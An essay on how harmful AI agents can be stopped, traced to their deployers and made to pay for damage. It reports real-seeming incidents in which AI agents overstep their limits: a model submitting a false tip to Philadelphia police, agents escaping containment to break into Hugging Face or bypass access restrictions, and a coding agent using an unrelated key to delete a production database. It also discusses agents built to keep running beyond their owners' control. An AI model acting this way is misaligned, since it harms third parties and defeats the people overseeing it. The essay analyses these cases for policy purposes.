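Most popular agents depend on models from very few developers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents at the end of 2025. Nearly all of them relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, so three companies could stop most of these products. But the index covers only agents that were popular or came from large companies, and a criminal may use others. Nine of the 30 also let users choose between models from several developers, so losing one model might only interrupt them.

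Twenty of the agents had a documented way for the deployer to pause or stop them, but four had none even though they ran autonomously. On some business platforms, the only option was to stop every agent at once. The researchers read documents and didn't test the products, so a few may have an undocumented stop button.

Events in June 2026 showed how widely a developer can shut off access to its AI models. On 12 June the US government issued an export control directive that suspended access to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) explains that this included foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said that to comply it would have to disable both models for all its customers. The government lifted the controls on 30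 June, and the company began restoring access the next day.

For almost three weeks, no customer's agent could use either model, wherever its deployer lived. Even a hacker in Moscow, whom an American arrest warrant could not reach, would have lost access. But the hacker could have switched to another model, as honest customers presumably did. Withdrawing a model reliably stops an agent only if no other available model can do the same work.

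The withdrawal also raises a due-process objection. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department never explained the controls and that Anthropic still didn't know the reason for them when they ended. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) adds only that the department had reviewed national security concerns. A company can't easily contest an order without knowing what it allegedly did wrong, and its customers are even less able to.

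An emergency can justify acting before giving reasons, but the government could still give them within a few days and let the company respond. Closing the account behind one harmful agent is much easier to defend than withdrawing a model, because the model's other customers keep their service.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

A developer can cut off an agent only if the developer knows something is wrong. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It claimed to remember someone matching the description near the scene and asked the police to get in touch. The police system flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached homicide investigators (Hutchinson, 2026, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*).

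Anthropic had instructed the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable. This should have been an easy case, since Anthropic had both developed and deployed the agent and nobody had to trace it across the internet.

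Anthropic disclosed the tip along with several other problems. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes Claude using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some cases involved websites of American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. That is fair for the false tip, which went to spam, but the police haven't explained why it did, so the outcome may have been luck.

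Tracing a harmful AI agent is difficult partly because there are so many records to search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a July search of about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests, which found the three break-ins the company disclosed that month. The search used an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across these in August while collecting material for METR, an outside evaluator, and found a fourth break-in, which had happened in January.

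Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those and found no other break-ins as serious as the four. A person reading one transcript a minute would need about 77 working years to review that many, so a developer has to rely on AI to find misbehaving AI, even though this can fail, as it did in the earlier search.

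Faster detection would have saved the police some trouble, but it probably wouldn't have stopped the tip, because submitting a form takes seconds. Anthropic could have prevented the tip by blocking form submissions. An off switch is more useful against an attack that lasts for days, like the one on Hugging Face.

### Open-weight models on rented computers

If the ticket agent's deployer downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a rented cloud machine, the developer never receives the agent's requests, so it can't refuse them or search the transcripts. The cloud company can still shut down the machine, but it may not know that it has reason to. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that many companies renting out computing power already monitor AI systems, but may not see the harm an agent does elsewhere. A cloud company might see heavy traffic to a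 ticket site without knowing that the agent is using stolen passwords.

The company will probably act only after the ticket site complains. The deployer can then rent from someone else, just as criminals do when they lose a host.

A deployer who runs the agent at home doesn't need a cloud company, and Chan and colleagues note that no intermediary can monitor an agent that runs locally. An internet provider could disconnect the house and police could seize the computer, but someone must first identify the house. Until then, the ticket site can only block the agent's attempts one by one.

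### Finding the person responsible

Chan and colleagues propose identity binding, which would make an AI agent traceable to its deployer, much as a number plate lets the police trace a car without displaying its owner's name. Somebody first checks the deployer's identity and then links it to the agent or its actions. A trusted intermediary could keep the name confidential and release it for a legal case. It could also confirm only that a real person is answerable for the agent.

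They also propose agent IDs, which would each belong to one running copy of an agent, with its own tools and memory, because two customers can use the same model in very different ways. If the ticket agent started ten helpers, their IDs could link back to it. If several websites each suffered a small theft, their operators could then discover that they were dealing with the same agent.

Existing records provide only part of the information needed to trace a harmful AI agent. A login token identifies an account on one service, and an internet address may change or be shared by many people.

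In *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology with funding from Microsoft, Tang and Saadé (2026) explain why accounts aren't enough to trace an agent's actions. An agent can log in once and then take thousands of actions, perhaps through other agents and on behalf of several people. The account record shows who logged in, but not which agent acted or who gave it permission.

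Tang and Saadé want records of who authorised an agent, where it ran, how its configuration changed and which rules applied to it. Their model is the software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program. They also want deployers to be able to withdraw an agent's access if its behaviour changes. The records would help an honest company find out what went wrong, but a criminal has no reason to keep them and good reason to falsify them.

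#### Signed requests

A website can identify some agents by their digital signatures. When one of these agents requests a page, the company that runs it attaches a signature made with a secret key. The website checks the signature using the company's public key. If the signature is valid, the request came from that company's agent. The signature doesn't name the customer, but the website's owner can complain to the company, which can look up the account.

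Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues studied, only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Seven published stable labels and internet addresses that websites could use to recognise them. Six used labels resembling those of an ordinary Chrome browser, which made them look like human visitors. For 21, the researchers found no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI. These figures are almost a year old, and more agents may sign their requests now.

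Developers also published little about safety. *Challenges in Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes an earlier index of 67 agents, in which fewer than one developer in five had published a formal safety policy and fewer than one in ten had reported safety tests by outsiders. In the later index, 135 of 240 entries on safety had no public information. The two indexes used different methods to select agents, so comparing them doesn't show whether safety documentation is improving.

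Signatures identify only the agents whose operators choose to sign their requests. A website could block every unsigned request, but that would also block people, whose browsers don't sign requests either. To block only unsigned agents, it would need another way to tell agents from people, and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to do this, are unreliable.

Chan and colleagues suggest that websites give agents a separate interface, with a simpler layout and higher usage limits to encourage honest deployers to use it. In an emergency, a website could close that interface without shutting people out. A harmful agent could still use the main interface, but it would have fewer legitimate agents to hide among.

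Certificates could vouch for an agent's safety, but the history of website privacy seals is discouraging. A company then called TRUSTe sold these seals, often without making the checks it claimed to make. A 2009 study found that websites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than those without it. A seal that is easy to get may appeal most to businesses that people have reason to distrust.

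#### Customer checks

Banks have to verify who their customers are. Cloud companies could do the same before renting someone enough computing power to run a capable model. This would help even if the agent carried no ID, because once investigators traced an attack to a rented machine, they could ask the cloud company who was paying for the machine.

The obvious gap in customer checks is resale. The criminal marketplace MaxiDed sold servers through middlemen, so a check by the hosting company would have identified only a middleman. Resellers would need to check their customers too, and some would do it badly or accept stolen identity documents. Customer checks also don't cover an agent running on someone's home computer.

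#### Privacy

All these schemes make it harder to use an agent anonymously. Chan and colleagues warn that this could expose people to harassment and discourage whistleblowers. Anyone who stole the records could also use them to pick out valuable targets. The records could be very revealing, since people may ask the same agent to look up their symptoms, book a clinic and write to a lawyer.

Chan and colleagues accept that identity binding won't suit every use of agents. A sensible rule would require a verified identity for actions that can do serious damage, such as moving large sums or renting hundreds of computers, but let people read anonymously. Intermediaries could require a court order before releasing a name, much as internet providers share customer information in criminal investigations. A court order requirement wouldn't protect people from leaks, so intermediaries should also keep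 as little identity data as possible and delete it promptly.

#### Reporting incidents

Victims are sometimes the only people who can see what an agent is doing, particularly if it runs on a private computer. Chan and colleagues therefore want a system that lets people and other agents report harmful agents to someone who can act. When they wrote, voluntary organisations were already collecting reports about AI, but governments and companies were not committed to responding.

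States have passed reporting laws since then, though these arguably didn't cover the Hugging Face break-in. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still describes the infrastructure for detecting and remedying agents' harmful behaviour as less mature.

Companies may keep quiet about their mistakes to protect their reputation. Aviation has confidential reporting for this reason, and something similar might help AI companies learn from each other. But victims must still be told. The Philadelphia police, for example, needed to know that the tip in their system was false.

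A reporting system would also attract false reports, and AI can produce convincing ones with little effort. The Philadelphia tip was a small example of this. Requiring a verified identity would reduce false reports, but might also deter employees from reporting their employers.

#### What tracing is needed for

A victim can often defend itself without knowing where an attack comes from. Tang and Saadé note that defenders can isolate machines, fix flaws and revoke access before tracing the attack. Hugging Face did much of this before it knew whose agents had attacked it. But somebody still has to find the agent's computer or its deployer to protect the next victim.

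The evidence will often be uncertain, especially if attackers plant false clues. Tang and Saadé worry that without agreed standards of proof, governments will either do nothing or act on incomplete evidence. The standard could depend on how severe the action is. A cloud company might reasonably suspend a machine for a day on good but incomplete evidence. A permanent ban should require stronger evidence, and a prosecution stronger evidence still.

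Even a quick shutdown doesn't undo what the agent has already done. Chan and colleagues recommend building ways to reverse agents' actions, as banks do with fraudulent payments. This would work for the ticket agent's purchases, but not for a stolen file that the thief has already read. Easy reversal may also make deployers careless if somebody else bears the cost, so Chan and colleagues suggest that deployers might have to pay an insurance premium for it.

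### Agents that outlast their owners

This kind of tracing works only if there is a person to find. *Self-Sovereign Agent* argues that an agent could eventually earn enough to pay for its own computing and keep running after its owner loses interest or disappears. The paper describes four levels of independence.

| Level | How the agent keeps running | Who could still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person pays for everything | That person, by ending the program or withdrawing its credentials |
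| 2 | The agent's earnings cover its costs | The company hosting it |
| 3 | Copies run in several places | Several hosts, if they remove copies faster than new ones appear |
| 4 | The copies also adapt when conditions change | No single organisation |

The table slightly understates the chance of switching off agents that use a hosted model. If they all send their requests to one developer, that developer can cut them off once it recognises them, however many hosts they run on.

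Nobody has demonstrated an agent at the fourth level, and the evidence for the second is thin. One man reported that his agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. Another system costs about $1 an hour to run in some configurations, according to its makers, or $168 for a week of continuous use. An agent with those earnings and that running cost would just about support itself, but the figures come from different systems and don't show that the earnings would last.

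In a 2025 test on complete freelance projects, such as architectural design, a leading agent succeeded only 2.5 percent of the time. Agents have improved greatly since then, so this result is no longer very reassuring.

A few real projects have some of the features in the table. Truth Terminal is a chatbot with its own social media account and cryptocurrency wallet, and Spore.fun lets agents reproduce and compete with each other. But most projects of this kind rely on a single source of income, usually selling "meme coins" (cryptocurrencies based on jokes), so a change in one platform's rules could put them out of business.

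*Self-Sovereign Agent* argues that a builder might give up control of an agent to protect the income it earns, so that no single platform could end the business by suspending an account. This motive isn't fully convincing, because the builder would still need a way to collect the income, and the paper expects early versions to share a wallet with their builder. Investigators could follow the money to the builder, who could stop the agent by emptying the wallet.

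The better reply is that some people will release such an agent as an experiment or to cause harm. According to the paper, cloud companies and governments can make these agents rarer but are unlikely to eliminate them. That is probably right. The paper also compares these agents to early malware, which was rare at first but still did lasting damage. The comparison depends on how much damage a rare agent could do, and one that earns $200 a week can't rent much computing power.

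Ownerless agents may more often be ones that somebody has forgotten. An employee sets one up and then changes jobs, and the charges keep going to the company card. The unattended program described earlier spent six weeks ordering attacks from a website that police had already seized. Cloud companies could deal with many such cases by asking customers every few months whether to keep an agent running, and suspending it if nobody answers.

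For more independent agents, the paper recommends watching for unusual patterns in automated computer rentals, making fully automated purchases harder, and requiring a human in sensitive transactions. These measures would inconvenience many legitimate businesses that automate their purchases, so they make the most sense for large orders.

Another way to reach an agent without an owner is through its money. No bank can close a cryptocurrency wallet that the agent controls with its own key, but the issuers of some digital currencies can freeze the coins in it, as Tether did with funds at the Russian exchange Garantex. The paper also suggests that courts could seize an agent's assets without giving the agent the legal standing of a company.

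If a cloud company finds a harmful agent and gets no answer from its owner, it could suspend the program and keep the files for a few months, unless the files are themselves dangerous. Suspending the agent stops it on that machine as effectively as deleting it. The owner may be unable to object for an innocent reason, such as a long stay in hospital, and can ask for the files back on returning.

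## Should those who build and deploy agents pay for the harm?

Suspending a harmful agent doesn't compensate anyone it has harmed. If an agent deletes a clinic's appointment records, the clinic will want someone to pay for restoring them, and the agent normally has no money. A court can order the deployer, the developer, or both to pay.

The threat of an order to pay also deters the people behind the agent. The developer's engineers may test it for longer, and the deployer may give it fewer passwords. *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (Axios, 2026) stresses that a company that expects to pay has a reason to look for risks before it releases a model.

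Liability should work best on large AI companies, which have money and are easy to sue. It will do much less about deployers who are anonymous, without money or abroad, unless someone else has to pay for the harm they cause. Cybersecurity offers only limited guidance, because software makers have mostly avoided paying for the harm their products cause.

### How software makers avoided liability

Companies usually sell software under a licence that promises very little and caps what the customer can recover. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines estimated its losses at about $500 million, and CrowdStrike's lawyer replied that the contract limited the company's liability to less than $10 million. Delta sued anyway, and in May 2025 a judge in Georgia let most of its claims go ahead.

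The cap doesn't bind people who never signed the contract, but American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, under what lawyers call the economic loss rule. This rule might be an obstacle for Hugging Face if it sued OpenAI, since much of its loss was the cost of investigating the break-in and rebuilding machines.

In 2023 the Biden administration proposed making software companies liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions, with protection for those that followed good practice. Congress never passed such a law.

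The European Union chose duties enforced by regulators. Its Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 requires makers of products with digital parts to sell them without known exploitable flaws and to supply security updates, generally for at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. Most of the other duties begin on 11 December 2027, so nobody can yet tell how well they work.

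The fines don't go to victims. The Act also leaves out most services that run only on the provider's own computers, so it may not cover a hosted AI agent.

### Does liability improve security?

There is hardly any direct evidence for software, because its makers have so rarely had to pay. The closest evidence comes from bank cards.

In 2001, the security researcher Ross Anderson compared how countries handled cash machine fraud. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, American banks had to prove that the customer was wrong, while customers in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands had to prove that the bank was wrong, which was almost impossible. Anderson reported that American banks suffered much less fraud, even though they spent less on security. Banks in the other countries had little reason to look for weaknesses because their customers bore the losses. The comparison covers only a few countries,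 which also differed in other ways.

From October 2015, American card networks assigned the loss from a counterfeit card used in a shop to whichever party, the shop or the bank, had not switched to chip cards. Visa reported that by December 2018, counterfeit fraud had fallen 76 percent at shops that had switched. The chips reduced fraud because they are hard to copy, and liability gave shops a reason to buy the new terminals. Criminals also moved to online purchases, where a chip doesn't help.

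Laws that require companies to tell customers about data breaches work less directly, by exposing careless companies to bad publicity and lawsuits. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti estimated in 2011 that such laws had reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6 percent.

Companies seem to improve security when they bear the losses and know what to buy. Shops could buy a chip terminal, but no equivalent product makes an AI agent safe, so AI companies might respond less predictably.

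### Negligence and strict liability

A company that causes harm must pay for it under negligence only if it failed to take reasonable care, but under strict liability it must pay however careful it was.

Suppose a firm runs an AI agent that has a 4 percent chance each year of breaking into someone else's network and doing $10 million of damage, so the expected harm is $400,000 a year. For $100,000 a year, the firm could keep the agent in a well-monitored environment, which would reduce the chance to 1 percent and the expected harm to $100,000. The firm ought to take this precaution, because it prevents $300,000 of expected harm a year and costs $100,000. Any further precaution would cost more than the harm it prevented.

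| Expected yearly cost | No precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| To the firm, under negligence | $400,000 | $100,000 |
| To victims, under negligence | $0 | $100,000 |
| To the firm, under strict liability | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| To victims, under strict liability | $0 | $0 |

If courts work perfectly, the firm takes the precaution under either rule because doing so is cheaper. The rules differ in who bears the remaining $100,000. Under negligence, the victims do, because the firm did everything a court could reasonably ask.

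The choice of rule also affects whether the firm runs the agent at all. Suppose the agent earns the firm $150,000 a year before the costs of precaution and harm. Under negligence, the firm spends $100,000 on the precaution and keeps $50,000, while strangers lose $100,000 on average, for a combined loss of $50,000. Under strict liability, the firm would lose $50,000 itself, so it would switch the agent off. Shavell made this argument in 1980 about dangerous activities in general.

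The choice of liability rule matters more for AI agents than for most products, because a large risk may remain even when companies take reasonable care. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate theory if reasonable care can't eliminate the danger to third parties. A negligence rule can still lead companies to take the right precautions, but it gives them no reason to run fewer agents, and it leaves victims to pay for most of the accidents that remain.

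Mistakes by courts weaken negligence more than strict liability, because a victim suing for negligence has to trace the attack to the firm and also show which precaution the firm should have taken. If victims can trace half the attacks, and can prove carelessness in 40 percent of those, a careless firm expects to pay $80,000 a year, so it would skip a precaution that costs $100,000. Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove carelessness. The firm would take the precaution, because it would expect to pay $200,000 a year without it and $150,000 with it, including the precaution's cost.

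The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risk, bases its case for strict liability largely on this difficulty. Developers make design and training choices in private, so victims can't inspect them. The institute's model bill would hold developers of the most powerful systems strictly liable for catastrophes those systems cause, much as the law already does for ultrahazardous activities such as blasting.

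### Developer or deployer?

In late April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor was working for PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent, which was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a problem with its credentials. In a file that had nothing to do with its task, it came across a key to PocketOS's cloud account, and with that key it deleted a storage volume. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the volume held PocketOS's production database and that the backups were close by.

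Several companies could have prevented this. PocketOS could have stored the key where the agent couldn't access it and kept the backups somewhere safer. The cloud provider could have required a second confirmation before deleting a database. Cursor could have made its agent ask permission, and Anthropic could have trained the model not to use keys that nobody had given it.

Economists generally want to put liability on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. If 1,000 companies use the same model, and each could spend $20,000 a year on closer supervision, the total would be $20 million. If the developer could reduce the risk by the same amount by spending $2 million on training and testing, the developer should do it. But if one of those companies leaves a master key in an ordinary file, that company is better placed to prevent the harm, because it can move the key in ten minutes and the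 developer doesn't know the key exists.

The developer is usually better placed to change how a model behaves wherever it is used, while the deployer controls what a particular agent can reach. The deployer should pay for more of the harm if it retrains the model, removes safeguards or gives the agent a dangerous task, and the developer should pay for more if the deployer is an ordinary customer using the product as advertised. A person who asks an agent to book a flight can't be expected to test whether it will attack the airline. When one company is both developer and deployer, as OpenAI was in July, the payment doesn't need to be divided.

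The companies can also divide the cost by contract, which works well in principle because a developer that accepts more liability can charge more. But the Future of Life Institute (2026) objects in another model bill that developers routinely use contracts to push liability onto small businesses that have little ability to test or fix the underlying model. If a small business accepts a risk it can't pay for, the victim bears the loss.

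Making both companies liable to the victim avoids much of this. The victim can collect from either one, and the companies can then argue about how to split the cost. Legal fees are higher and the dispute may take years, but the victim doesn't have to wait for it to end.

#### Can a company be liable like an employer?

Employers pay for the wrongs their employees commit at work, even if the employer was careful. Some scholars want to apply the same rule to AI agents. But LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that the rule applies only if the employee committed a tort, a wrong for which a court can award damages. An AI agent can't commit a tort if it has no legal duties to breach.

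LawAI proposes giving agents legal duties. A legislature could get much the same result by making deployers liable for anything their agents do that would be a tort if a person did it. Courts could then use familiar standards of conduct without deciding whether software can have legal duties.

California has taken a smaller step with AB 316, which stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. According to the website Humanoid Liability, they can still argue that they used ordinary care, that the AI didn't cause the injury or that nobody could have foreseen it. A careful developer whose agent does something unforeseeable would therefore still have a good defence.

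### Washington's proposals in 2026

American politicians disagreed more about whether a new law was needed to make AI companies pay than about whether the companies should pay. A Senate subcommittee discussed the question at a hearing on attacks by AI agents on 30 September 2026. The hearing's chair, Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, argued that agents are products and that "the people who made it" should be responsible if a recklessly made agent crashes a hospital emergency room, as Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports.

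#### The Hawley–Murphy bill

The next day Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that they had introduced it, but LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, described only plans to introduce it. The opening of Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, uses the word "announced", which could mean either.

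Hawley had described the bill as covering reckless design by AI companies and reckless deployment by users, with criminal penalties for hacking. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives the details. The bill would amend the CFAA, the main American hacking law, under which the July break-in is hard to prosecute because the law requires intent. A deployer would face civil and criminal liability for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking. A developer would face both if it failed to use reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack.

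"Should have known" is a negligence standard, which is easier to prove than recklessness. If this account is accurate, the bill is tougher on developers than Hawley's description suggests. Every leading developer knows that its models can hack, because it tests them for this ability. The outcome of a trial would therefore depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable.

That is a sensible basis for damages but a weak one for prison sentences, because engineers disagree about what reasonable containment looks like and standards change every few months. Murphy wants executives to face possible jail time, a threat they would certainly take seriously. But if an honest misjudgement could bring a criminal charge, companies might stop running the tests that reveal what their models can do. Limiting criminal penalties to recklessness would reduce that risk.

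#### Strict liability from Trahan and Ohm

A week after the hearing, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released draft legislation called the CLAIM Act. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that it would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. On damages, it goes further than the Hawley–Murphy bill, because a developer with excellent safeguards would still have to pay.

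Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, recommended to the subcommittee that both developers and deployers be strictly liable, but only for serious physical injury or death connected with an AI cyberattack. LaCasse adds that Ohm also suggested letting consumers sue under the CFAA when an agent attacks them. Victims can already sue under that Act, so the change would help only if it also relaxed the intent requirement.

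Ohm's limit reserves liability without proof of negligence for the worst harm, so it would not have helped Hugging Face, where nobody was hurt. Most computer attacks cause financial losses rather than injuries, so most victims would still have to prove negligence.

#### Older bills

Hawley had already introduced the AI LEAD Act with Senator Dick Durbin in 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). Bexis (2025), a blog by lawyers who defend product companies, lists four ways to sue under it: negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for a defect that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. Victims could sometimes ask a court to infer a defect without identifying the exact fault (Leake & Andersson, *Product Liability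 Claims Against AI Developers*). Deployers would be liable if they substantially altered a system or misused it (UIC Law Library, *AI as a Product*).

The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would give both developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes this as a move towards product liability. By contrast, a "light-touch" federal framework described by The Fulcrum would not hold developers responsible when a third party misuses their tools.

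| Proposal | Who would pay | When they would pay | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and some deployers | Negligence, broken warranty or an unreasonably dangerous defect | Introduced in the Senate, 2025 |
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act | Developers and deployers | Failure to prevent foreseeable harm | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and deployers | Unreasonable safeguards (developers) or reckless hacking (deployers) | Announced 1 October 2026 |
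| CLAIM Act | Developers | Harm even after reasonable care | Draft released October 2026 |
| Ohm's recommendation | Developers and deployers | Serious injury or death, even after reasonable care | Proposed to senators, 30 September 2026 |

#### The White House and the FTC

The Trump administration preferred lawsuits under existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that on 9 October the administration's new AI task force warned companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, or face unspecified consequences.

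Existing law has advantages. Judges have applied negligence law to railways and cars without waiting for a statute on each, and Ohm praised the common law for this flexibility. Courts also rule on harm that has already occurred, whereas a rule written in 2026 may address a danger that has disappeared by 2028.

But a company responds only to liability it expects. Eastland found few precedents on who pays for a rogue agent or how careful a developer has to be. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Filling such gaps may take years of appeals, while the harm continues. On 2 December, *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) still found essential gaps, especially for developers.

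Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), objects to the idea that agents act independently, and thinks such language helps companies escape blame. On 25 September he said that "if someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", nobody asks what to do about the tool. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that he didn't want new laws yet. The FTC has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR.

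Ferguson is right that an agent makes a poor defendant, but his comparison leaves out the hard cases, such as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to. The better question is whether OpenAI should have contained them. The FTC can pursue that question without proving intent, because the law it enforces bans unfair practices that cause substantial injury.

The FTC also generally can't fine a company for a first violation of that ban. It can impose an order, then seek penalties if the company breaks it. Ferguson had also opposed a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing tool that could produce fake reviews, because he didn't think a developer should be held responsible for what customers might do with a general-purpose tool. His position fits OpenAI's own test well but leaves it unclear what a developer owes when its customer deploys the agent.

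### Europe's new product rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. A maker must pay for harm caused by a defective product even if no one proves the maker was careless, and a product can be defective because its maker failed to supply a security update.

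The claimant still has to show a defect, so this isn't the pure strict liability of the numerical example. Makers also usually have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. This defence could be very useful to the maker of an AI agent that behaves in an unprecedented way.

The directive does much more to help claimants prove their cases. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

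Only individuals can claim, so businesses such as Hugging Face and PocketOS couldn't claim anything. Individuals can claim for injury and for damage to property or data that they don't use for work. If an agent deleted someone's family photographs, that person could claim the cost of recovering them.

Another proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped businesses too. It still required fault but let courts presume that the fault had caused the AI system's harmful output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. A European company attacked by someone else's agent therefore depends mainly on its own country's negligence law.

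### Deployers who can't pay or can't be found

None of these rules deters a deployer with too little to lose. Suppose the firm in the example owns only $1 million. Without the precaution, it expects to lose 4 percent of that, or $40,000, a year. The precaution would cut the expected loss to $10,000 but cost $100,000, so the firm does nothing. The precaution would pay for itself only if the firm had more than about $3.3 million at stake.

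Anonymity also weakens liability. If victims can trace only one attack in five, a solvent firm pays $80,000 a year without the precaution and $120,000 with it, even under strict liability. Tracing agents to their deployers would therefore make liability more effective.

Some deployers are criminals. Kurt Gaudette of the security company Dragos told the Senate hearing about an AI model that guided an attacker into a water facility's control network and attempted more than 2,800 credential attacks. Such an attacker won't buy insurance, and only the developer is likely to be both reachable and able to pay. How much the developer should pay for a crime its customer chose to commit is a hard question. Making it pay for every such crime would be as unreasonable as making a phone company pay for every fraudulent call, but it could reasonably have to pay if its own computers showed clear signs of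 an attack and it ignored them.

#### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model can't watch for such signs or withdraw the model later, and anyone can remove its safeguards. 葉 reports that the British security company Mindgard got Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, to produce dangerous information about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

A developer that gives its model away earns no revenue from it to pay for the harm, and can't charge risky users more. Full strict liability might therefore stop companies with assets in the West from releasing capable open-weight models. Some people would welcome that, but more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged governments not to ban such models, arguing that they help defenders. Developers beyond the reach of Western courts would also keep releasing them.

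An EU directive lets people harmed by a foreign manufacturer's product claim from the importer. This works for a washing machine, but someone who downloads a model from a foreign website may be its only importer. The directive also exempts free software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for harm the product causes. It seems right to hold the company liable, since it chose the model and can test it, but this liability can't reach a criminal who runs the model at home.

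#### Proving what caused the harm

Even a solvent defendant pays only if the victim can show that it caused the loss. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face by getting past weak containment and using credentials that other people had exposed. Several companies could argue that the break-in would have failed if someone else had been more careful.

The best evidence is in the defendant's records, which gives companies a reason not to keep detailed logs of their agents, since victims may be unable to prove their case without them. Courts could correct this by presuming that a company's agent caused the harm if the company failed to keep reasonable logs. The company should be able to rebut that presumption, because a small firm may have lost its records innocently. Ferguson has stressed audit trails, and Zweifel-Keegan expects companies to need records of who authorised each task and with what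 permissions.

### Insurance, bonds and the developer's backstop

Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy for defendants who can't pay. If the firm with $1 million had to carry $10 million of cover, a well-informed insurer would charge it about $400,000 a year if it skipped the precaution and $100,000 if it took it, before adding the insurer's own costs. The firm would take the precaution to get the lower premium, just as a rich firm would take it to avoid liability.

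This depends on the insurer knowing whether the firm is careful. If the insurer charges every firm $250,000, the precaution saves the firm nothing. Cyber insurers have struggled with this. The British think tank RUSI concluded in 2021 that cyber insurance had improved customers' security less than people had hoped. Insurers have since become stricter about measures such as multi-factor authentication.

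Insurers may also refuse to sell the cover. In January 2026 the data company Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that let them exclude harm caused by generative AI from ordinary business policies. One reason for caution is that a single flaw in a popular model could cause losses for thousands of policyholders in the same week, whereas house fires are mostly independent. Some specialist insurers sell cover for AI failures, but probably with limits far below what a catastrophe would cost.

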